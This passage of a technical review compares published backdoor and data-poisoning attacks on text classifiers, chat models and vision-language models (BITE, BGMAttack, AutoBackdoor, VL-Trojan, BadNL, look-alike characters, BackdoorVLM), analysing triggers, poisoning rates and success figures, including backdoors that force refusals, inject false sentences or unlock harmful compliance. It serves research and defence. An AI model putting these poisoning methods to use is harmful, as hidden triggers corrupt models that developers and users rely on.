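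In each round, a language model suggests places where new words would sound natural. BITE picks the word whose score could rise the most, makes all the edits that introduce it, then moves on to another word. The finished trigger is a set of words that together push the classifier towards the label. An attacker needs the training data or a similar public dataset to compute the counts, though Gupta and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the texts the attacker contributes.

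This signal is close to the reason a backdoor forms, since models learn during training which words predict a label. A nonsense string predicts the label from the start, but BITE has to build the association because its trigger words also occur in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues report that BITE had a much higher ASR than two other inconspicuous attacks when they altered 1% of the data. They left out attacks that insert a fixed word or sentence, arguing that these already succeed almost every time but are easy to notice.

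### When the rewriting is the trigger

An attacker can also skip the search. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents BGMAttack, in which the attacker has a generative model rewrite each text to be poisoned, then changes the text's label. Generative models use words in slightly different proportions from human writers, and a classifier can learn to associate that difference with a label, so no particular word or sentence structure has to serve as the trigger. To set off the backdoor, the attacker has the same model rewrite the input. The attacker needs a text generator and some training data to alter, but no access to the target.

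With ChatGPT as the generator and BERT as the target, the attack success rate averaged 97.35% over five datasets. It ranged from 90.24% on short film reviews to 99.48% on long ones, probably because a longer text gives the classifier more evidence of who wrote it. Clean accuracy fell by 1.81 percentage points on average, but by 5.43 on the short reviews.

These results required a lot of poisoned data. Li, Yang and colleagues altered about 15% of each dataset, which is more than 1,000 of the short reviews. On news stories, they had to alter at least 3% to get an ASR above 90%. When Li, Zeng and colleagues tried BGMAttack with 0.3% of the short reviews, or about 21, its ASR was 25.5%. They used a simpler rewriting instruction, which may have made the trigger weaker, but the lower poisoning rate probably caused most of the drop.

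ASR can also be misleading for a rewriting attack, because the rewrite may change the text's meaning. On a dataset of abusive tweets, Li, Zeng and colleagues found that attacks using ChatGPT had success rates above 90%, which they attribute to ChatGPT's tendency to remove offensive language. A classifier that labels the cleaned-up tweet "non-toxic" may be correct, but the experiment still counts that label as a successful attack.

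The backdoor could also activate by accident, because many people use ChatGPT to polish their writing. The clean-accuracy tests in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* would probably miss these false activations, because all five datasets are older than ChatGPT.

Choosing a more distinctive style reduces the amount of poison needed. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used a language model to rewrite film reviews in a named style while keeping the labels correct. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a biblical style gave an ASR of 92.0%, but a tweet style gave only 26.1%. Picking the style is therefore a way of selecting a trigger by hand. An optional step ranks the rewritten texts with a clean classifier and uses those it scores as least typical of the attacker's label. This step needs the classifier's predictions but no gradients. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against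 LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) extends style triggers from classifiers to models that generate text.

### Agents that propose triggers

By 2025, researchers had begun to hand the whole process to language-model agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a multi-step task. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a topic and an output the backdoor should produce. The agent proposes a natural phrase as the trigger, writes the poisoned examples, reviews them and starts the fine-tuning.

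AutoBackdoor's agent reviews each example in a feedback loop, accepting, revising or discarding it based on whether the trigger sounds natural and whether the response contains the intended output. The agent does not check whether the trigger produces a working backdoor, so AutoBackdoor automates the choice of a plausible trigger but does not search for the most effective one.

The results fit that description. In one task, the trigger was a common phrase for a type of restaurant, and the model was supposed to recommend a particular chain. In the other, the model had to state a falsehood about the same company. The table compares AutoBackdoor with a fixed trigger at the start of the instruction, using 200 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones.

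| Model | Recommendation: AutoBackdoor | Recommendation: fixed trigger | Falsehood: AutoBackdoor | Falsehood: fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.34% | 98.72% | 98.33% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 94.66% | 94.72% | 63.14% | 90.20% |

AutoBackdoor never beat the fixed trigger here, and on Qwen it did far worse in the second task. Li, Li and colleagues write that with 100 poisoned examples it outperformed two other attacks on Qwen in that task, but in their table it scored 43.73%, below the other attacks' 46.86% and 48.67%. The recommendation figures may be somewhat inflated, because an unpoisoned model asked about that type of restaurant might often name the same well-known chain.

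The agent's advantage was that its poisoned examples looked more natural. GPT-4 rated their naturalness 5.00 in every setting, compared with about 2.00 for the fixed trigger. Language models both polished and graded the examples, so human readers might rate them differently.

A natural phrase also changes who sets off the backdoor. Only the attacker knows a nonsense string, but ordinary users will type the name of a kind of restaurant. This suits an attacker who wants to bias recommendations, but it would be a serious drawback in an attack that has to stay hidden until a chosen moment.

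Li, Li and colleagues also poisoned GPT-4o by uploading 200 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and report an ASR of 99.85%. They call this a black-box attack because they could not see the model's parameters. But they controlled all the data for the fine-tuning run, which gave them much more influence than an attacker who slips a few examples into another developer's dataset.

### What the character search gains and gives up

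The character search doesn't need to query the target model, so an attacker can run it before the target exists. The attacker can also use the resulting string as the trigger for any output, whereas EST-Bad must repeat its search for each new label because its loss depends on the label.

The character search doesn't need access to the target model, but it also doesn't measure the backdoor. A string can score well because it disrupts the surrogate encoder, yet be no easier for the target to learn than a string with a mediocre score. Training several copies of a model, each with a string from a different part of the score range, would show whether a lower cosine similarity leads to a higher attack success rate. Liang and colleagues do not report this experiment.

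*Trigger Where It Hurts* (2025) tests candidate triggers on a small surrogate model that already contains a backdoor, and scores them by how well they produce the intended behaviour. This score is closer to what the attacker cares about, but someone has to build the backdoored surrogate first, and the target may still respond differently.

A defender who has the finished model has an advantage over the attacker, because the model's loss can measure the backdoor only after the poisoned training. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses the suspect model's loss to guide a language model towards the hidden trigger, then retrains the suspect model with the triggers it finds.

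| Attack | What the attacker searches | Signal | Access needed | What the attacker poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character search, Liang and colleagues | Strings of characters | Change in a text embedding | Outputs of a surrogate encoder | Training data |
| TrojLLM, Xue and colleagues | Trigger tokens and prompts | The target's preference for the chosen label | Replies from the target | The prompt |
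| EST-Bad, Li, Zeng and colleagues | Single words | Loss on a clean surrogate | The surrogate's gradients | Training data |
| BITE, Gupta and colleagues | Sets of words | Link between words and labels | Training data or a similar dataset | Training data |
| BGMAttack, Li, Yang and colleagues | Nothing; rewriting is the trigger | None | A text generator | Training data |
| AutoBackdoor, Li, Li and colleagues | Natural phrases | An agent's check of naturalness and content | A language-model agent and control of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data |

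## Does a trigger found on one model work on another?

Liang and colleagues made triggers on four versions of CLIP and used each version's triggers to poison the same target, OpenFlamingo, whose own image encoder was one of the four. With two of the other three, the image trigger alone had almost no effect, and with the third it worked about two-thirds of the time. Adding a string found by character search to the question raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 97% in every case. They conclude that the text trigger depends less on access to the target than the image trigger does. Their results support this conclusion for the two triggers used together, but don't show how much the character search contributed, because a random string or an ordinary word might have worked as well.

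### Conflicting training signals

Because poisoned examples and nearly identical clean ones push the trained layers in opposite directions, Liang and colleagues expect a trigger to be easier to learn if it moves the two kinds of input apart. The search is based on this reasoning.

In the extreme case, the trigger changes nothing that reaches the trained layers. Treat each response as a simple choice between "banana" and the true caption. The model then has to give "banana" the same probability *p* for every input. With *M* poisoned examples and *N* clean ones, training maximises

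$$M\log p+N\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at *p* = *M*/(*M* + *N*). For 116 poisoned examples in about 23,200, that is 0.5%. The model would almost always give the ordinary caption, with or without the trigger.

Now suppose the trigger shifts the representation by Δ, and the trained layers score "banana" with a list of weights *w*. The trigger changes the score by *w*·Δ, which can never exceed the length of *w* times the length of Δ. If "banana" should have a 1-in-10,000 chance on clean inputs and an even chance on triggered ones, the trigger has to raise the natural logarithm of the odds by about 9.2. So

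$$\lVert w\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{9.2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

For two representations of length 1, the length of Δ is the square root of 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.96, Δ has length 0.28, so the weights must have a length of at least 33. At a similarity of 0.5, Δ has length 1, and the minimum falls to 9.2. Training can therefore build the backdoor with a smaller change to the weights when the trigger is more disruptive, which should take fewer poisoned examples.

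The layers of a real VLM are not linear, so this only illustrates the tendency. It also assumes that the trigger shifts every input in roughly the same direction, because the same weights have to work for all of them. That is a reason for the image trigger's objective to include a part that pulls poisoned images together. But used alone, this part gave an ASR of only 16.64%, while the part that separates poisoned images from clean ones reached 88.96% in the same test. Pulling the poisoned images together helps little if they still overlap with the clean ones.

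Experiments on plain image patches suggest that keeping the encoder fixed increases the amount of poisoned data needed to plant a backdoor but doesn't prevent one. In *BackdoorVLM*, with the image encoder still fixed, the patch never made LLaVA refuse a request at a poisoning rate of about 1%, but it succeeded 99.3% of the time at about 5%. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with VL-Trojan, reports a similar result on OpenFlamingo. With 10% of the data poisoned, all six of its image attacks had success rates above 76%. The encoder apparently preserves some trace of an ordinary patch, and enough poisoned examples can train the other layers to use it.

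### The main experiment

Liang and colleagues took their instruction data from two parts of MIMIC-IT, a large collection of images with instructions and responses. The instructions in LADD ask for descriptions of single images, and those in Spot the Difference ask how two images differ. They poisoned 116 examples in each part with both triggers. For Spot the Difference, they put the patch on one image of each poisoned pair, and the false response named that image as the one with the banana.

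They then tested both poisoned models on captioning, using photographs from COCO and Flickr-30K, another captioned set. The COCO percentages are all multiples of 0.02 and the Flickr-30K percentages are all multiples of 0.1, so the tests probably used 5,000 photographs from COCO and 1,000 from Flickr-30K. The attacker in this experiment knew the parameters of the target's image encoder but nothing about the rest of the target model.

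| Attack | Trigger | LADD, tested on COCO | LADD, tested on Flickr-30K | Spot the Difference, tested on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Image patch | 37.30% | 52.80% | 26.80% |
| Blended | Second image mixed in | 30.72% | 24.50% | 37.18% |
| ISSBA | Hidden pattern, different for each image | 10.36% | 12.10% | 2.08% |
| FTrojan | Change to image frequencies | 0.78% | 0.10% | 1.42% |
| SIG | Wave pattern | 0.88% | 0.20% | 2.32% |
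| VL-Trojan | Optimised patch and searched string | 99.82% | 99.90% | 99.98% |

The abstract reports a lead of 62.52 percentage points, the difference between 99.82% and 37.30%. This lead does not measure the text search's contribution, because all five baselines change only the image. The baselines also use no knowledge of the target's encoder, while VL-Trojan optimises its patch on that encoder. The optimised patch scored 99.94% on COCO without any text, so the lead would have been slightly larger without a string, and the advantage in this experiment comes from the image trigger.

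The last column shows that the backdoor can work even after the task changes. The model learned it on questions about the differences between two images, but it still responded to the triggers when asked to caption a single photograph. The target model was the same in both tasks, though, so this is evidence of transfer between kinds of data, not between models.

The check on clean performance is somewhat weaker than it looks. Liang and colleagues measured ASR in the question-and-answer format used in training, but calculated CIDEr, the caption-quality score, with OpenFlamingo's standard captioning prompt, which contains no question. A steady CIDEr score therefore doesn't show how the model answers ordinary questions in the training format. Even so, the model is unlikely to wrongly answer "banana" often in that format, because clean training examples outnumbered poisoned ones by about 199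 to 1.

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) lists VL-Trojan among earlier attacks, most of which it criticises for relying on access to a model's internals or changing its training objective. That objection is fair for the main experiment but not for the surrogate test. The paper also describes VL-Trojan's poisoned images as indistinguishable from clean ones to the image encoder, although the attack is designed to make them as different as possible.

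### Making the triggers on the wrong encoder

For the surrogate test, Liang and colleagues made the image trigger and the string using a different version of CLIP, then poisoned the data and trained OpenFlamingo as before. The first row of the table gives results for an attacker with the right image encoder, for comparison. All figures are for COCO.

| CLIP version used to make the triggers | Image trigger alone | Image trigger and searched string |
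|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, the target's own | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| RN50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

The image triggers depended heavily on the encoder. Patches made on ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 did worse than the unoptimised BadNets patch, which scored 37.30% with the same number of poisoned examples. A patch tuned to one encoder can rely on features that another encoder doesn't use. Liang and colleagues' plots of the target's image embeddings are consistent with this, since images poisoned with the surrogate-made patches stayed mixed in with the clean ones.

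Image triggers did not transfer better from encoders with architectures similar to the target's. ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 are vision transformers, like the target's encoder, while RN50 is a convolutional network, which processes images quite differently. Yet RN50 produced the only image trigger that worked reasonably well. This may be luck, since there was only one patch per encoder. Even so, attackers couldn't tell beforehand which surrogate would work.

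Adding the string almost removed these differences. It raised the success rate by 96.62 percentage points for ViT-B/16, 98.96 for ViT-H/14 and 35.16 for RN50. With the target's own encoder, it made no useful difference. The success rates of 99.94% and 99.82% correspond to three and nine failures on 5,000 photographs.

A backdoor string only has to be recognisable to a new model, because training on the poisoned examples teaches that model how to respond to it. The failed image patches show that a trigger may not be recognisable, since a fixed encoder can fail to pass it on to the layers being trained.

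The test is also narrower than "black-box" might suggest. It used only one target, and the surrogates came from the same CLIP family as that target's image encoder. An attacker who knew nothing about the target would have to guess the family correctly or hope that a trigger found on a different family would still work.

### How much of the success came from the text?

A second experiment in the same paper seems to count against the simplest reading of the surrogate test, which is that the string caused nearly all of the attack's success when the image trigger failed. Liang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo. They made the triggers for the target's own image encoder and poisoned 0.25% of LADD, or about 58 examples. The next table combines those results with the ones for 116 examples, all for COCO.

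| Poisoned examples | Plain patch | Searched string alone | Optimised image trigger alone | Both optimised triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 58 (0.25%) | 0.66% | 0.96% | 96.68% | 97.86% |
| 116 (0.5%) | 37.30% | Not reported | 99.94% | 99.82% |

With 58 examples, the string alone failed. It scored 0.96% on COCO, or about 48 of 5,000 photographs, and some of those may have had bananas in them, since banana is one of COCO's object categories. On Flickr-30K, it scored 0.10%, or one photograph in 1,000.

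It also added little to the image trigger. The gain was 1.18 points (about 59 photographs) on COCO and two photographs on Flickr-30K. The COCO gain is larger than chance differences between test photographs would normally produce, but Liang and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, and repeated training runs might vary by that much.

Their explanation is that a text trigger needs a higher poisoning rate. This is plausible, because backdoors often appear suddenly as the number of poisoned examples grows. Here, the plain patch's success rate rose from 0.66% to 37.30% when the number of poisoned examples doubled. A string that does nothing with 58 poisoned examples might work almost perfectly with 116.

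The 2024 paper doesn't test that, however, because it gives no figure for the string alone with 116 examples. The surrogate results therefore have at least two possible explanations. The string may have been enough by itself at the higher rate. Or the string and a weak image trigger may each have supplied part of the signal and passed a threshold only together. In the second case, the string would be much less useful to an attacker who can change only the text.

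Crediting the search would also require testing random strings of the same length and a plain word, each combined with the same image trigger. If twenty random strings averaged a 99% success rate in the surrogate test, the search would have been unnecessary, even though the text trigger worked on the new model. If they averaged 20% and the searched string still scored 99%, that would be good evidence that searching with CLIP's similarity score had found something useful. Several random strings are needed because a single one might be unusually good or bad.

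### Fewer poisoned examples

Liang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 1%. Attacks succeeded more often at higher poisoning rates, but captions of clean photographs tended to get worse. At 0.1%, or 23 examples, VL-Trojan's attack success rate was above 80%, while the baselines' rates were close to zero.

These runs used both triggers and assumed access to the target's image encoder. The string alone had no effect with 58 poisoned examples, so the result with 23 almost certainly comes from the image trigger. An attacker who knows the encoder can therefore succeed with very few poisoned examples. An attacker who has to rely on text probably needs more, but the paper gives no minimum for text alone.

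The success rate also depended on the attacker's chosen output. With 23 poisoned examples, it changed when "banana" was replaced with "turtle", "tiger", "telephone", "chair" or "bicycle". Liang and colleagues also tried descriptions of a banana from one word to several words long, and success tended to fall as they got longer, perhaps because the model had more to learn from the same few examples. An attacker who reuses a searched string for a new target word therefore can't assume that it will work equally well.

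### The target reads text with a different component

OpenFlamingo reads questions with its language model, which is MPT-1B in the smallest version, while the strings' scores probably came from CLIP's text encoders. The first row, labelled with the target's own encoder, is therefore a full-access baseline only for images, where the attacker has the component that will process the trigger. It is still a transfer test for text, because nobody chose a string by measuring its effect on OpenFlamingo's language model. The results show that strings made on several CLIP models worked in combination with image triggers, but not how much worse they were than a string made on OpenFlamingo's language model. Measuring that difference would show how much the text trigger depends on access to the target.

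The two components probably respond differently. CLIP condenses a whole question into one embedding, so the other words dilute the effect of an added string. A language model keeps a separate internal vector for each token, and later positions can draw on any of them. A rare string may therefore be easy for the language model to detect even if it hardly changes CLIP's embedding. The two also split text into tokens differently, so a character that causes a large jump in CLIP's score may not do so in OpenFlamingo.

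The language model's parameters stay fixed, but its internal vectors pass through the cross-attention layers, which training adjusts. If the string affects these vectors consistently, those layers can learn to favour "banana" when the string is present. Many strings might have such an effect, so a search may not be needed to find one.

The surrogate test may have produced high scores because the search finds strings that disrupt language models in general, whichever encoder does the scoring. It is also possible that almost any odd string works as a trigger once there are 116 poisoned examples. Liang and colleagues don't list the strings, so readers can't tell whether the surrogates all led to the same one.

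The domain-shift paper gives some of the missing information. It used OpenFlamingo as the target, trained it on LADD and tested it on COCO, with "banana" as the output. Liang and colleagues planted several text triggers without any image trigger. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the results were:

| Text trigger | Length in characters | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed words | 6 | 4.78% |
| Fixed words | 12 | 54.38% |
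| Short sentence | 12 | 51.28% |
| String found with GCG | 6 | Above 99% |

The last row shows that text alone can be enough at this poisoning rate. This makes the first explanation of the surrogate results more likely, since the string probably could have worked without help from the image. The first row shows that some short triggers fail, so not all added text works.

This still doesn't test the character search, because GCG is a different method that uses a model's gradients to choose tokens. Its strings tend to contain special characters, and Liang and colleagues suggest that these worked because they are rare in the training data. If rarity is the reason, an attacker might get the same result by picking a few unusual symbols at random. The table doesn't test this, because it includes no random string.

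### Other targets and the journal version

Changing the surrogate while keeping the same target doesn't test whether one trigger works on several targets, which an attacker would also want to know. In the abstract of the journal version of *VL-Trojan*, published in July 2025, Liang and colleagues describe the attack as robust across "architectures" as well as model sizes. The corresponding sentence of the 2024 abstract does not include the word "architectures".

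The journal abstract also reports a much smaller lead over the baselines, 15.68 percentage points instead of 62.52. If the attack still succeeded nearly every time, the best baseline must have scored about 84%, compared with 37.30% in the earlier paper. Stronger baselines, a higher poisoning rate or a different target could account for that. The description of the image trigger has also changed, from a strategy of "isolating and clustering" to "active reshaping of poisoned features", so the method may be different. The abstract doesn't explain the new figure, and the public preprint is still the original version from February 2024, so the 62.52-point lead can't be taken as the attack's current advantage.

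*BackdoorVLM* provides better, independent evidence about other targets. It reimplemented VL-Trojan with one searched string and an optimised patch, and tested it on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the attack made both models refuse every triggered request. When the goal was to replace "car" with "banana", which is closest to the original experiment, it succeeded 68.3% of the time on LLaVA and 55.9% on Qwen, mostly because of the text part of the trigger. One string can therefore work on more than one target, although success depends on the goal. Training also changed the language models in these experiments, so the backdoor could form in more of the model's weights than in OpenFlamingo.

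A trigger may also transfer well because its designer did not tune it to any model. This is a main finding of the domain-shift paper, in which Liang and colleagues compared attacks when the attacker's training data differed from the user's images and questions. Their attack, MABA, puts fixed symbols in the text and coloured patches in the image. It uses CLIP only to decide where to put them, by finding the words and image regions that matter most. They tested MABA on OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and Otter, and report an ASR above 97% with 0.2% of the data poisoned. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well an attack holds up when the data changes, MABA averaged 0.682 and BadNets 0.318. Those figures are for the text and image triggers together, but they show that an attack can work on new data and new models without a character search.

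## Do searched characters work better than ordinary words?

Published results do not show that searched characters work better than ordinary words. The closest comparison is in *BackdoorVLM*, where the attacks' results differed on only one goal, replacing "car" with "banana". On that goal, a searched string with an image patch did better than an invented word with a patch on one model and worse on another. The invented word without a patch did better than the searched string with its patch on both models. But these triggers differ in several ways besides the search, so the results don't show that searching is useless.

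Older papers on "character-level" triggers seem to offer more evidence, but they test other kinds of trigger.

### What "character-level" can mean

An attacker can misspell a word in each poisoned text, replace letters with look-alikes, or add a fixed string found by a search. Researchers have called all three methods "character-level".

| Trigger | What the attacker does | What the poisoned examples share |
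|---|---|---|
| Edited word | Misspells one word in each text | A changed word, but a different one each time |
| Look-alike character | Swaps letters for similar ones from another script | Often the token that the model receives |
| Searched string | Adds the same string to every text | The whole string |

The last column is important because a model learns a backdoor from whatever the poisoned examples have in common. If the trigger varies between examples, the model has less to learn from.

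In the domain-shift paper, Liang and colleagues also call fixed words "character-level" triggers, to distinguish them from sentences. So their finding that character-level triggers slightly outperform sentence-level ones is not about searched strings.

### Misspelled words

Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) compared misspellings, fixed words and fixed sentences as triggers for text classifiers in *BadNL*. They trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, on IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-5, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

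The misspellings were random, so one poisoned text might have "stadic" for "static" and another "offes" for "offers". With the misspelling at the end of the text, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.9% on IMDB, 92.3% on Amazon and 99.8% on SST-5. Fixed words and sentences scored close to 100% in most settings. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency, since a model can more easily link a label to a word or sentence that is always the same.

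Another of their results supports this explanation. When they inserted characters that take up no space on the screen, instead of misspelling a word, the ASR rose to 99.9% on IMDB, 99.3% on Amazon and 100% on SST-5. The invisible characters made the tokenizer replace the whole word with a special token for unknown text, so the model received the same token whichever word the attacker had altered. A visible edit can produce a huge number of different misspellings, or even a real word, such as "ideal" from "ideas".

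The main tests used far more poison than most attackers could plant. Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the data contained the trigger. Nearly any regular cue should work at that rate, so the tests probably understate the differences between triggers in a realistic attack. When they used less poison on SST-5, fixed triggers still reached 100% with about 2% of the data poisoned. The invisible characters needed 3% to pass 90%, and a trigger that used a different word in each text to suit the context needed 6%.

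Rare words also tended to make better triggers than common ones. A common word appears in many clean texts with other labels, which weakens its link to the attacker's label and can cause false activations. A meaningless string avoids this problem even if it wasn't chosen by a search.

*BadNL*'s character-level trigger did worst, but this is not evidence against searched strings. A searched string is as consistent as a fixed word and rarer than most words. If a trigger's success depends on consistency and rarity, a searched string should work about as well as a rare word, but so should a random string.

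### Look-alike characters

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced letters with look-alikes from other scripts. The text looks normal to a reader, but BERT's tokenizer often replaces the altered word with the unknown token. They argue that this token is the real trigger. They picked the look-alikes at random in their translation experiment, so the characters could vary while the model still received a consistent signal.

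They first poisoned 3% of the training data for a BERT model that detects abusive comments, so that it would pass abusive comments as harmless. Replacing one character at the start of a comment gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 83.70%, and replacing three gave 98.65%. In the middle of a comment, the rates were 68.64% and 96.43%. With three characters replaced at the start, 87 poisoned comments, or 0.3% of the training set, were enough to reach an ASR of 97.91%.

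Position had a much larger effect in translation. Li, Liu and colleagues trained an English-to-French model to add a false sentence whenever the first few characters of the input were replaced with look-alikes. Three replaced characters triggered the false sentence 99.8% of the time at the start of the input sentence, 35.6% at random positions and 5.7% at the end. In a third experiment, on question answering, a trigger learned in one position could still work in another. Comparing two triggers can therefore be misleading if they appear in different places, but how misleading depends on the task.

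These results don't carry over directly to searched strings. Even in BERT, a string of ordinary letters does not usually become an unknown token, because the tokenizer can split it into short pieces from its vocabulary. Many newer language models, including those inside LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, also break unfamiliar characters into bytes instead of using an unknown token. These models could still learn a look-alike character as a trigger, but different look-alikes would produce different tokens, so an attacker who picked them at random would no longer get the same token each time, which helped in 2021.

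Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, showed that a single look-alike letter can control what Stable Diffusion draws. Their attacker retrains the text encoder and distributes the altered version, rather than poisoning someone else's training data. The attacker can therefore attach a chosen scene to almost any character, emoji or word, and doesn't need to search for a character that already disrupts the encoder. They measure success mainly by how similar the embeddings and pictures are to the intended ones, so their figures are not comparable with an attack success rate (ASR).

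All this work predates instruction-tuned VLMs such as LLaVA. It is useful mainly for identifying the factors a fair test has to control: consistency, rarity, length and position.

### Five goals on two vision-language models

*BackdoorVLM*, from November 2025, tests searched and hand-picked triggers on the same data and the same two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For most goals, the training set has about 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%.

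The benchmark has five attack goals. In targeted refusal, the model has to give a fixed refusal. In malicious injection, it answers normally and then adds the attacker's sentence. A jailbreak makes it comply with a harmful request, and the benchmark scores compliance by the opening words of the response. Concept substitution replaces "car" with "banana" in answers about cars. Perceptual hijack makes the model respond as if every picture were the Mona Lisa.

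The fixed-word trigger is an invented eight-letter word. The plain bimodal trigger combines this word with a small patch of random noise, and the VL-Trojan trigger combines a searched string with an optimised patch. The word and the string both go at random positions in the question. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Goal | LLaVA: word and patch | LLaVA: VL-Trojan | LLaVA: word alone | Qwen: word and patch | Qwen: VL-Trojan | Qwen: word alone |
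|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Malicious injection | 99.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreak | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Concept substitution | 77.5 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 38.8 | 55.9 | 77.5 |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

The two bimodal triggers are the fairest pair to compare, since both have a text part and an image part. On four of the five goals, they differ by less than one percentage point. They may not be equally good, though, because two attacks that both succeed almost every time at 1% poisoning could differ greatly at 0.1%.

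Concept substitution is the only goal with room for a difference between the triggers, and the results on the two models point in opposite directions. VL-Trojan was 9.2 points behind the plain bimodal trigger on LLaVA and 17.1 points ahead on Qwen. False activations don't explain its lead on Qwen. Without any trigger, the attacker's output appeared 3.0% of the time for the plain version and 1.5% for VL-Trojan, so subtracting these rates slightly widens the gap.

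The word alone beat VL-Trojan by 4.7 points on LLaVA and 21.6 on Qwen. This is a strong reason for an attacker who can choose any trigger to use the word. It is weaker evidence about how well the search works, because only the VL-Trojan training examples also contained a patch.

### How much of the difference is noise?

Two odd concept-substitution results suggest that gaps of this size may not mean much. The first involves a trigger made of the same invented word and three other uncommon words. A model trained on this trigger could ignore the other three words and do as well as with the invented word alone. Yet the four-word trigger scored 61.2% on LLaVA and 69.8% on Qwen, compared with 73.0% and 77.5% for the invented word alone. The 11.8-point drop on LLaVA is larger than VL-Trojan's deficit on that model.

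The other odd result is on Qwen, where adding the noise patch to the invented word cut the ASR from 77.5% to 38.8%. The patch might have interfered with learning, but on LLaVA it raised the ASR slightly. *BackdoorVLM* gives one figure for each condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. If the same word's ASR can change this much for reasons unrelated to a search, a 17-point gap between two triggers is weak evidence that the search helped.

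Hand-picked text triggers also differed a lot from one another. A fixed sentence at the end of the question scored 53.1% on LLaVA but only 18.2% on Qwen, where 8.1% of inputs without it also counted as successes. So whether the searched string works better than ordinary text depends on which text it is compared with.

### Separating the text from the image

After training on both parts of the bimodal triggers together, *BackdoorVLM* also tests each part alone. In refusal, injection and jailbreak, the text part of the VL-Trojan trigger succeeded at least 98.9% of the time, while the patch succeeded at most 2.9% of the time. The plain bimodal trigger showed the same pattern. Concept substitution is again more informative. The next table includes two other bimodal attacks, Dual-Key and a reimplementation of MABA, the attack from the domain-shift paper.

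| Trigger parts | LLaVA: text | LLaVA: image | LLaVA: both | Qwen: text | Qwen: image | Qwen: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word, noise patch | 74.2% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 29.8% | 5.7% | 38.8% |
| Searched string, optimised patch (VL-Trojan) | 66.2% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 51.4% | 3.2% | 55.9% |
| Symbols around words, blended pattern (MABA) | 47.7% | 8.3% | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.6% | 50.1% |
| Ordinary English verb, optimised patch (Dual-Key) | 22.6% | 9.7% | 36.4% | 14.5% | 11.2% | 26.5% |

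The VL-Trojan text alone achieved most of the full trigger's success on both models. On Qwen, its lead over the invented word was slightly larger without the image patches, at 21.6 points. The better patch therefore doesn't directly explain the lead, although the patches were present in training and may have affected how well each model learned the text.

The ordinary verb did worst on both models. This fits the finding in *BadNL* that common words make weaker triggers, and suggests that an odd string may have an advantage over everyday words. But the verb always came at the start of the question, while the invented word and the searched string varied in position, so the triggers differed in more than rarity. The invented word, which was also odd but did not come from a search, did best on LLaVA.

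### A harder test

The supplement to *BackdoorVLM* describes a second version of the experiment, in which the attack success rates (ASR) are no longer near their maximum. For every poisoned example, the training set also has one example with only the text trigger and one with only the image trigger, both with normal responses. The model therefore has to learn that neither trigger is enough by itself. The table gives the ASR when both triggers are present.

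| Goal | LLaVA: word and patch | LLaVA: VL-Trojan | Qwen: word and patch | Qwen: VL-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 81.7% | 98.8% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| Malicious injection | 45.6% | 96.8% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Jailbreak | 24.0% | 99.3% | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Concept substitution | 26.8% | 62.6% | 16.4% | 33.8% |
| Perceptual hijack | 49.6% | 77.8% | 84.7% | 92.7% |

VL-Trojan won nine of the ten comparisons, some by a wide margin. Its wins probably have more to do with the patch than with the searched string, although they look like the string's best result in the benchmark.

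In malicious injection on LLaVA, the attack with the plain bimodal trigger succeeded 45.6% of the time when both parts were present and 42.6% with the text alone. The model had evidently learned the word but could hardly detect the noise patch. The word was paired with the attacker's response in half of the relevant training examples and with a normal response in the other half, so a success rate near 50% is unsurprising if the model mostly misses the patch. With VL-Trojan, the rates were 96.8% with both parts and 0.2% with the text alone, which means that LLaVA could detect the patch.

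One patch was random noise at a random place in the image. The other was a pattern that the benchmark's creators had optimised on 500 images and always put in the same corner. The second should be easier for a model to detect, which would produce this result.

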